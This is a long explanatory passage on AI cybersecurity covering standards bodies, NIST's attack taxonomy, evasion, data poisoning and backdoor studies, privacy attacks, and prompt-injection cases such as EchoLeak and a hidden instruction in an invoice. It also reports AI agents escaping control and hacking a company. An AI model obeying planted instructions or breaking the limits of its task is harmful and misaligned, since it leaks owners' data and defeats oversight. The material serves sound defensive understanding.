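# Cybersecurity risks of AI in national standards and international declarations

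## How AI and cybersecurity meet, and which documents deal with it

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and the information on them from people who have no right to read, change or block them. Criminals and spies use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into systems. People also attack AI systems, as they attack other software. In 2026, AI systems broke into computers that nobody had told them to enter. Governments and standards bodies have responded with a large and rather untidy set of documents, ranging from laws that carry fines to non-binding summit statements.

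### What an AI system consists of

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. The core of a modern AI system is instead a *model*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which are set by a process called training. During training, a computer runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times with more examples. The examples are the *training data*, and the final numbers are the *model weights*. For a large language model, the type behind chatbots, the training data is mostly text, and the basic task is to predict the next fragment of text. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

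Much of what is unusual about AI security follows from this. A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The model's behaviour, however, isn't written down anywhere in a form that a programmer can read. When someone finds a flaw in an ordinary program, its maker can usually find the faulty lines and replace them. A model's maker has to train it further or put filters around it, and often cannot be sure that either has fixed the flaw. A language model also receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and the web page it is summarising as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from material to be read.

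A chatbot on its own only returns text, while an *AI agent* is a model connected to tools that let it act. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, says an agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or send an email, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. In larger systems, several agents work under coordinating software. Agents often use their owner's accounts and passwords, so an error that would only produce bad text in a chatbot can cause an agent's owner to lose a database.

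### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally divide what they protect into three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The definitions used here come from *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry by OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, which took them from NIST, the US standards institute.

*Confidentiality* means that only those with permission can see a piece of information. A thief who copies a company's model weights breaches it, even though the company still has the file and the model runs as before. A *Sample Glossary* that draws on the international standards organisation ISO counts both individuals and processes among the "entities" that may lack authorisation. On that reading, an AI agent that opens a file outside its permissions breaches confidentiality, even if no human sees the contents.

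*Integrity* means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information. It also includes authenticity (the information comes from its apparent source) and non-repudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent it). The typical AI case is *data poisoning*, which is tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. For example, someone who adds doctored messages to a spam filter's training data can cause the filter to let their own advertisements through.

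*Availability* means timely and reliable access. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding an AI service with requests designed to make the model compute for as long as possible, until customers get no answer.

None of this covers a model that is merely wrong. A chatbot that invents a court case has a reliability problem, but if nobody tampered with it, its integrity in the security sense is intact. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote in their guide, is broader. It covers events that endanger one of the three properties "without lawful authority", but also violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use rules, and imminent threats of such violations. These added categories can include a good deal of conduct in which no information leaks, changes or disappears.

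### Tool, target and source

An AI system can play three different roles when something goes wrong.

In an *AI-enabled attack*, a person or group uses AI to carry out all or part of a cyberattack. For example, a fraudster might have a language model write a faultless email in the victim's language, with a link to a fake login page.

An *attack on an AI system* targets its model, its data, its software or the machines it runs on. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text where a language model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in white text on a white web page, telling any AI assistant that reads the page to forward its owner's inbox to a certain address.

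AI can also carry out an intrusion that nobody ordered. The US agencies call this a *control incident*, which roughly means that an agent breaks the limits on its task without its operator or an attacker telling it to. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI that OpenAI had trained to probe for digital weaknesses escaped human control and hacked another company on its own.

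These are roles in an event, and one model may play all of them in the same week. One event can also involve several roles. The assistant that forwards the inbox is first a target and then, without its owner noticing, a tool. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server causes both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, with the agent as the source and the server as the target. But as NIST, NSA and CISA point out, a control incident may have no victim in the cybersecurity sense. Their examples include an agent that makes unauthorised payments and one that moves physical machinery without permission.

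The roles are worth keeping apart because different groups have to defend against each, and a document written for one group may be of little use to the others. AI-enabled attacks can hit anyone with a computer, including organisations that have never used AI, and much of the protection is familiar, such as prompt software updates, backups and a second login step. AI developers can help by training their models to refuse to assist with such attacks. Attacks on an AI system are mainly a problem for whoever builds or runs that system. In a control incident, the danger comes from the operator's own agent rather than an intruder, so the operator has to contain the agent, watch it, and be able to stop it.

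Defenders also use AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, covered this use under the heading "Defend", next to "Secure" (AI as target) and "Thwart" (AI as the attacker's tool). It had no comparable heading for AI as source. Eleven months later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions".

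### What force each kind of document has

A *law* binds everyone within its scope, and the state can punish those who ignore it. Laws about technology tend to set a goal and leave the method open. For example, the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It names data poisoning and some other attacks, but it does not set tests or thresholds for meeting the requirement. A US executive order is narrower than a law. The president uses it to instruct federal agencies, and it affects companies mostly through how those agencies then use their existing powers.

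Standards supply the method. A *voluntary standard* is a technical document that a committee of experts has agreed on and that no one has to follow. Such standards use the word "shall" often, which can mislead newcomers. "Shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation. Many security standards consist largely of *baseline requirements*, the minimum measures for every system in their scope. Organisations often come under outside pressure to follow a voluntary standard, because a customer may write it into a contract, an insurer may ask about it, or a government may make it a condition for suppliers. For example, NIST published its general Cybersecurity Framework for voluntary use in 2014, and a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it.

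The EU has a formal procedure for giving voluntary standards legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular law. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A finished European standard that has not been cited gives no such presumption. The company may choose another route, but then it has to show by its own evidence that it meets the law. Harmonised standards are therefore formally voluntary, but companies have a strong practical reason to use them.

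A *profile* selects and ranks the outcomes of a general framework for one particular use, without adding any duties beyond the framework's own. The current Cybersecurity Framework, version 2.0, is a long list of outcomes with codes such as PR.AA-05, which concerns who may access what. It does not rank them by priority for a bank or a hospital. Before NIST began the profile for AI, it had already made "community profiles" for fields including manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. More than 6,500 people joined the group that contributed to the AI profile.

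*Agency guidance* is advice that a public body publishes under its own name. Agencies can issue it much faster than a committee can agree on a standard, so it often addresses a new problem first. The joint US guide on control incidents, for example, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. One of its measures is to give an agent only the access its task needs. The guide lists the code PR.AA-05 beside this measure, so a company that already uses the framework can see where the advice fits.

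A *declaration* is a political statement by states, sometimes joined by companies. It is not legally binding, but a signatory that does not honor it risks embarrassment and perhaps a loss of goodwill. Declarations can also matter as a record of what governments were willing to say together, and later laws or standards sometimes adopt their wording.

Whether a document is a draft or final matters as well as its type. NIST usually publishes drafts for comment before the final version, and people cite the drafts as if they were final. The Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 was a preliminary draft, meant to gather comments for an initial public draft, which would also be open to change.

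### Who writes them

| Body | Where | What it is and does |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | US | Agency of the Department of Commerce; writes voluntary guidelines, frameworks and taxonomies (schemes that sort threats into named classes) |
| CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | US | Part of the Department of Homeland Security; helps protect civilian federal networks and advises operators of power, water and other critical services |
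| NSA (National Security Agency) | US | Signals intelligence agency; also protects military and classified systems, and publishes security guidance |
| NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre) | UK | Part of the intelligence agency GCHQ; advises government, companies and the public |
| AI Security Institute | UK | Government research body; tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day |
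| ETSI (European Telecommunications Standards Institute) | Europe | Standards body with companies, public bodies and researchers as members; can write harmonised standards |
| CEN and CENELEC | Europe | Twin standards bodies whose members are national standards organisations; can write harmonised standards |
| ISO and IEC | Worldwide | International standards bodies with national members; write joint standards on information technology, including AI |
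| TC260 | China | National committee for cybersecurity standards; drafts recommended standards (prefix GB/T) and some mandatory ones (GB) |

Of the three American bodies, NIST has the largest part in AI standards and the least power to compel anyone. On its *Super intelligence* page, NIST promises "voluntary guidelines, tools and other resources" for AI and support for international standards that are also voluntary. In China, as the last row of the table shows, a "standard" may be compulsory, and its prefix indicates whether it is.

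### Why US documents now say "super intelligence"

US federal documents have called AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" since the autumn of 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026, telling executive departments and agencies to use these terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order, as NIST quotes it, gives SI the definition that federal law already gives AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, which would seem to include spam filters.

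Recent American documents use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI. Elsewhere "superintelligence", usually one word, means a hypothetical intellect well beyond the best human minds, and a reader who assumes that meaning will badly misread the American documents. An "SI agent" in NIST's guidance is an AI agent, and an "SI control incident" need not involve a machine cleverer than its operators. NIST's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

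The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and published documents keep their wording until someone amends them. Both "AI" and "SI" can therefore appear within a single series. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) published NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, under the number AI 100-2. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition as SP 2400-102, which covers the security of "SI systems". Anyone searching only for "AI" may miss the newer document.

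Government agencies still don't use the terms consistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that agencies had mostly complied, but that both terms appeared on their websites, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The two terms may not always mean the same thing, since the federal order also asks for a proposed new statutory definition of SI, which Congress would have to decide whether to adopt.

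## Attacks on models and their training data

The standard reference on attacks against AI models is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft for comment in March 2023, and NIST published the first full edition in January 2024. The second edition, published in March 2025, updated and restructured the part on generative AI. Adversarial machine learning is a research field that studies attacks exploiting the way models learn from data. Vassilev and colleagues leave other break-ins, such as using a stolen password to get into a model's server, to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

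### The axes of NIST's scheme

The 2025 edition divides AI systems by type. *Predictive AI*, such as a spam filter or a credit-scoring model, assigns a label or a number to an input. *Generative AI* produces new text, images or sound. Within each type, the edition classifies attacks along four more axes.

| Axis | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the life cycle | Training or deployment | Pre-training (the first, longest round), fine-tuning (later rounds) or deployment |
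| Attacker's goal | To disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy | The same, or to enable misuse |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of training data, labels, model, inputs or source code; ability to send queries | Control of training data, model or outside material that the model reads; ability to send queries |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box (everything about the system), black-box (little or nothing) or grey-box (in between) | The same |

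"Privacy" here roughly means confidentiality, and it covers the model's weights as well as people's records. Misuse has no counterpart among the three traditional properties. The attacker wants a working system to do something its owner has forbidden, for example by persuading a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse (a *jailbreak*).

White-box attacks assume that the attacker knows everything about the target. Few attackers have this knowledge, but researchers study these attacks because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand less informed ones. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can attempt a white-box attack on it.

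Vassilev and colleagues also describe defences against each class of attack, but are rather pessimistic about them. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers therefore mostly adopt a defence because it seems to work, and a new attack may defeat it.

### Evasion

In an *evasion* attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The altered input is an *adversarial example*. The attacker usually wants a change that matters a great deal to the model and that a person would not notice, which makes this an optimisation problem:

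maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every feature i

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, d is the change to the input, and e is the most that any one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, may change. L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the input to make the loss large.

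A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose that a system checks signatures on images of 100 by 100 pixels, so that it has 10,000 features, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "genuine" and a negative one means "forged". If the attacker changes the pixels by d, the score changes by the sum of all the products wᵢdᵢ. To lower the score as far as the limit allows, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by e and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by e. Every term then pulls the same way, and the score falls by e times the sum of the absolute weights. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and e = 0.01, that is

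0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0

An image that scored +0.6 now scores −0.4, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same absolute size, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.01 instead of 1. A model can therefore work well on blurry scans and still fail when someone who knows its weights alters the image.

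Many neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over very small changes to their input. The gradient of the loss, which gives the effect on the loss of slightly changing each feature, can therefore be used in place of a linear model's weights. One well-known method takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, and stronger methods take many small steps.

Attackers without a model's weights can still send it inputs and use its answers to estimate which changes to those inputs would help mislead it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. This works surprisingly often, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Researchers have also made physical versions of these attacks,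 including printed glasses frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign. Attacks on malware detectors are harder to construct because the altered program still has to run.

Evasion outside the laboratory has been cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. Federal prosecutors described a man who used wigs in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images but, as far as the researchers could tell, had not optimised anything. NIST reasonably counts all of this as evasion, but it is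 weak evidence that criminals use the mathematical methods described above, which they may not have needed.

The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current model and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This takes considerably more computation than standard training and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

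*Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the method guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can overturn it. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so small changes to many pixels add up. In the signature example, 10,000 changes of 0.01 have a combined size of 1.0, so a guarantee that stops at 0.5 would not cover them. The method certifies only some inputs and reduces accuracy somewhat. Formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, is too slow for large models.

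Many other defences have failed. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another group got past thirteen defences by designing an attack for each. The defences' developers had often tested them only against existing attacks. Detecting altered inputs has turned out to be as hard as classifying them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to build a model that resists evasion and keeps its accuracy.

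### Poisoning

Unlike evasion, data poisoning changes the model itself by altering what it learns. The three main forms of poisoning differ in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to corrupt.

*Availability poisoning* makes a model worse at everything until it is useless. In 2008, researchers showed that spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail could train a filter to block legitimate messages. The owner tends to notice such an attack because accuracy falls. The usual defence is to clean the training data, for instance by dropping any example that lowers accuracy when added. Testing examples one by one takes a lot of computation, though later methods need less. Cleaning works only if the poisoned data looks different from normal data.

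In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the training data was corrupted. The loss of quality on clean text roughly followed a power law, C × (poisoned share)ᵃ. If the models responded smoothly to poison, a would be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this with data in which rare examples carry much of the information, for which their theory gives exponents below 2. With an exponent of 1.5, for instance, a tenth of the poison would do about a thirtieth of the damage. Small amounts of poison may therefore do more harm than a smooth response would imply.

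*Targeted poisoning* changes a model's output for a few inputs chosen by the attacker. For example, it can make a virus scanner let through one particular malicious program. Overall accuracy barely changes, so the attack is hard for the owner to notice. Developers can restrict who may edit the data and keep records of where it came from. They can also use *differential privacy*, a training method that limits the influence of any single record but reduces accuracy somewhat. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". For poisoning aimed at a whole subgroup of inputs, they cite a proof that no general defence is possible.

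*Backdoor poisoning* ties the bad behaviour to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a text. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the tester doesn't know what the trigger is, so an ordinary accuracy test will almost certainly miss the backdoor. Some defences search for a pattern that reliably flips the model's answers. Others inspect the finished model, and one of these required training thousands of comparison models first. Most defences assume a fixed trigger in an image classifier and work poorly when the trigger varies or depends on meaning. Without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

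Few real-world cases of poisoning have been documented. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, and spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to try to retrain its filter. Someone also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new submissions after release, which made it easy for outsiders to influence their training.

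Outsiders can also tamper with the training text of large language models, because developers collect much of it from the open web. An attacker can buy a lapsed web address that appears in a published dataset and put new content there. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by supplying a cryptographic fingerprint of each page for developers to check when they download the page. This takes little effort, but it doesn't detect text that was already malicious when the publisher took the fingerprint. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned text to filter out may be very difficult in a very large dataset.

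### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one), that share is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

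A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

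The backdoor was deliberately harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test it, the team compared the *perplexity* of the models' continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, expressed roughly as the number of equally likely choices for each next token. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

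One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. Although the share differed more than twentyfold, the results were similar, though not identical. In the curves Anthropic published, the final rise in perplexity with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the curves largely overlapped.

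Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the dilution by learning more from each example. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A hundredfold increase in the clean fine-tuning data made little difference.

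The result is solid for what the team tested, but the "250 documents" figure has been generalised further than it should be. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with a frontier model. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives *post-training*, the later rounds that turn a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly wore the backdoor away.

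*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely planted text is to reach a training set. Graf and colleagues simulated attacks through public comment sections, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, which gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible for automated posting. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. The study found that this removes gibberish-style poison, so the attack in the 250-document study may be one of the easier ones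 to stop, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived the rewriting.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a far more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model write an attacker's command. They poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then gave each model clean post-training to make it an AI agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this post-training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. When the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model wrote the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant, the figure for the largest model was 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well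 as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The attack succeeded much less often with less poisoned data. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The 2025 study found a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, though they were longer, so the total amount of text was similar. A small fixed number of documents does not seem to be enough for every kind of backdoor. Hu and colleagues credit the 2025 study with showing that backdoors survive post-training, but its own discussion leaves that question open.

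The 2026 studies also differ on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one roughly ten times larger kept less than 15%. Both results may well be right, because learning a vague preference is different from learning a fixed command, and the two teams measured success differently. Neither result supports a confident prediction for a frontier model.

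Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to an attack first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. This is true in principle, but in practice a filter has to catch nearly all of a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

### Privacy attacks and model extraction

The attacks so far make a model misbehave. In a privacy attack the model works normally, and the attacker learns something from its answers.

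*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, then knowing that someone's record was included reveals the diagnosis. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so in the simplest method, the attacker guesses that a record was included whenever the model's loss on it falls below some threshold.

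A common measure of an attack's success is its *advantage*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 records that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not, and guesses "member" for 600 of the first group and 400 of the second. The advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Random guessing gives 0, and a perfect attack gives 1. But the advantage is an average, so it can be low even when a leak is serious. An attacker who names ten members and makes no mistakes has an advantage of only 0.01, yet those ten people have lost their privacy completely. Researchers therefore also look at how many members an attack finds when its false-positive rate is very low.

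In *data reconstruction*, the attacker recovers the records themselves, and plain statistics can be enough to do it. If a firm with ten employees publishes their total pay before and after one of them leaves, the difference is that person's salary. Models leak data in a related way because they memorise some of their training data. Given a suitable opening, language models have produced real email addresses and phone numbers, and researchers have extracted fragments of *New York Times* articles starting from a single sentence. Larger models memorise more. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result suggesting that some memorisation may be unavoidable, because a model needs it to reach nearly the best possible accuracy.

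The main defence against both attacks is differential privacy. It requires that adding or removing any one record change the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε), where ε is the *privacy budget* and a smaller value means more privacy. Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each example during training and adding random noise. In the strictest version, the definition also caps the advantage in membership inference:

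advantage ≤ (exp(ε) − 1) / (exp(ε) + 1)

For ε = 0.1 the limit on the advantage is about 0.05, and for ε = 1 it is about 0.46. The noise also blurs useful patterns and reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose much larger values of ε. Vassilev and colleagues give a value of 19.61 for the 2020 US census. At that value the formula allows an advantage of almost exactly 1, so it guarantees practically no protection. Real leakage is usually well below this worst case, but the formula does not show how far below. NIST therefore recommends that organisations also attack their own models to measure the leakage, for instance by planting recognisable fake records in the training data and checking whether they can be recovered. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition.

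In *model extraction*, the attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to work out its weights or build a copy. If the model is linear and reports its exact score, each answer gives one equation, and the attacker can solve for the weights with school algebra. About 10,000 well-chosen queries would reveal all the weights of the signature checker described earlier. The attacker would then have everything needed for the white-box evasion attack. Extraction is often a step towards another attack of this kind.

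Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite results showing that exact extraction is impossible in general and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally intractable. These are worst-case results, and they don't rule out partial theft. In 2024, researchers used ordinary queries to recover one layer of several commercial language models, along with an internal dimension that the companies had not disclosed.

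A provider can limit the number of queries, return less detailed answers, or watch for suspicious patterns. All three inconvenience honest customers, especially heavy users. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these measures. Differential privacy gives no guarantee here, because it protects the training records and not the model.

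## Attacks on AI agents, supply chains and model weights

Unlike most of the attacks described so far, prompt injection requires almost no knowledge of machine learning, because the attacker only has to write a sentence and get a model to read it. If that model runs an agent with access to email, files or a bank account, the attacker can use all of them.

### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection works because a language model reads all its input as a single sequence of tokens. The surrounding software uses markers to separate instructions from tool output, and developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority over that output. But that priority is a learned tendency, and a suitably worded email can sometimes overcome it.

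Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which are useful because they interpret everything they read. The UK's NCSC (2025) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage it can do.

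In *direct* injection, the attacker is the person typing. A customer might tell an online shop's assistant to ignore its instructions and approve a refund. In *indirect* injection, the attacker puts instructions somewhere the model will read them later, and the victim is usually the person using the model.

Jailbreaking, by contrast, aims to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. An injected instruction may request an ordinary task, such as issuing a refund or forwarding an email. Safety training gives the model little reason to refuse such a task, even though the request comes from an attacker. The official vocabulary slightly blurs this distinction. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses one identifier for "prompt injection" under all four attacker goals, including misuse, the goal that covers jailbreaks. It gives indirect injection a separate identifier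 and lists it only under availability, integrity and privacy.

### From a planted text to a harmful action

Suppose a company's agent processes invoices and can read incoming mail, search the company's files and send replies. An attacker sends an invoice and writes in an extra paragraph, perhaps in white letters, that the accounts department needs the latest customer list sent to a certain address. When an employee asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, the agent opens the message, and the paragraph enters the same sequence of tokens as the employee's request. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it writes one command to search for the list and another to send it. The software carries out both because the agent has the necessary permissions. The employee may see only a note that the invoices are done.

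In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. Aim called it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to open it. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email as background material and follow the instructions to put internal data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then send the data to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

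An agent hijacked in this way may do the same damage as one that goes astray on its own, but the hijacking isn't a control incident as NIST, NSA and CISA define the term, because an attacker directed the agent.

### How often hijacking succeeds

The US AI Safety Institute, as NIST's AI centre was then called, tested agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). It used AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent doing simulated office work encounters planted instructions. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded in 11% of cases. The testers and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this agent, and the best succeeded in 81%. The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% figure mostly measured its resistance to attacks its developer could have known about.

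*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When attacks were adapted to each defence, using both automated search and human testers, success rates rose above 90% against most of them.

Repetition also helps the attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

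1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a defence that stops 99% of attacks may still be a poor one.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can overstate the danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes tests with an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, presumably because some scenarios resisted every attempt. In a coding environment, the attacker never succeeded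 in 200 attempts. A model's resistance to injection evidently depends heavily on its task, so a single success rate for a model is not very informative.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger test, a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded (more than 60,000), but nearly all the agents broke their rules in most of the tested ways within 10 to 100 attempts.

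Many companies have concluded that the model shouldn't be the last line of defence. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and research groups told NIST when it asked for advice on agents. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum wanted at least one enforcement layer that follows fixed rules and sits outside the model. A large group, including Okta and Cloudflare, wanted each agent to have its own identity, so that its owner could limit its permissions and revoke them within moments.

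### What the 2026 draft adds on agents

The 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has less than a page on the security of agents under its own heading. Attacks on agents are spread across several parts of the document. For example, tricking an agent into leaking an inbox could fall under indirect prompt injection or under "compromising connected resources", both of which that edition classes as privacy attacks.

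NIST released the draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on November 9, 2026, and describes it as "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems and corresponding mitigations". The draft has a separate index of attacks on agents alongside the general one, so that other documents can refer precisely to a particular attack. It otherwise keeps the axes of the 2025 edition. Comments are open until December 18, 2026, and the classes may change afterwards, so it would be premature to write them into a contract.

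### Poisoned models, packages and tools

Most organisations that build an AI system download a model, install software packages to run it, and connect it to tools that other people wrote. A *supply-chain attack* corrupts one of these components before the victim installs it.

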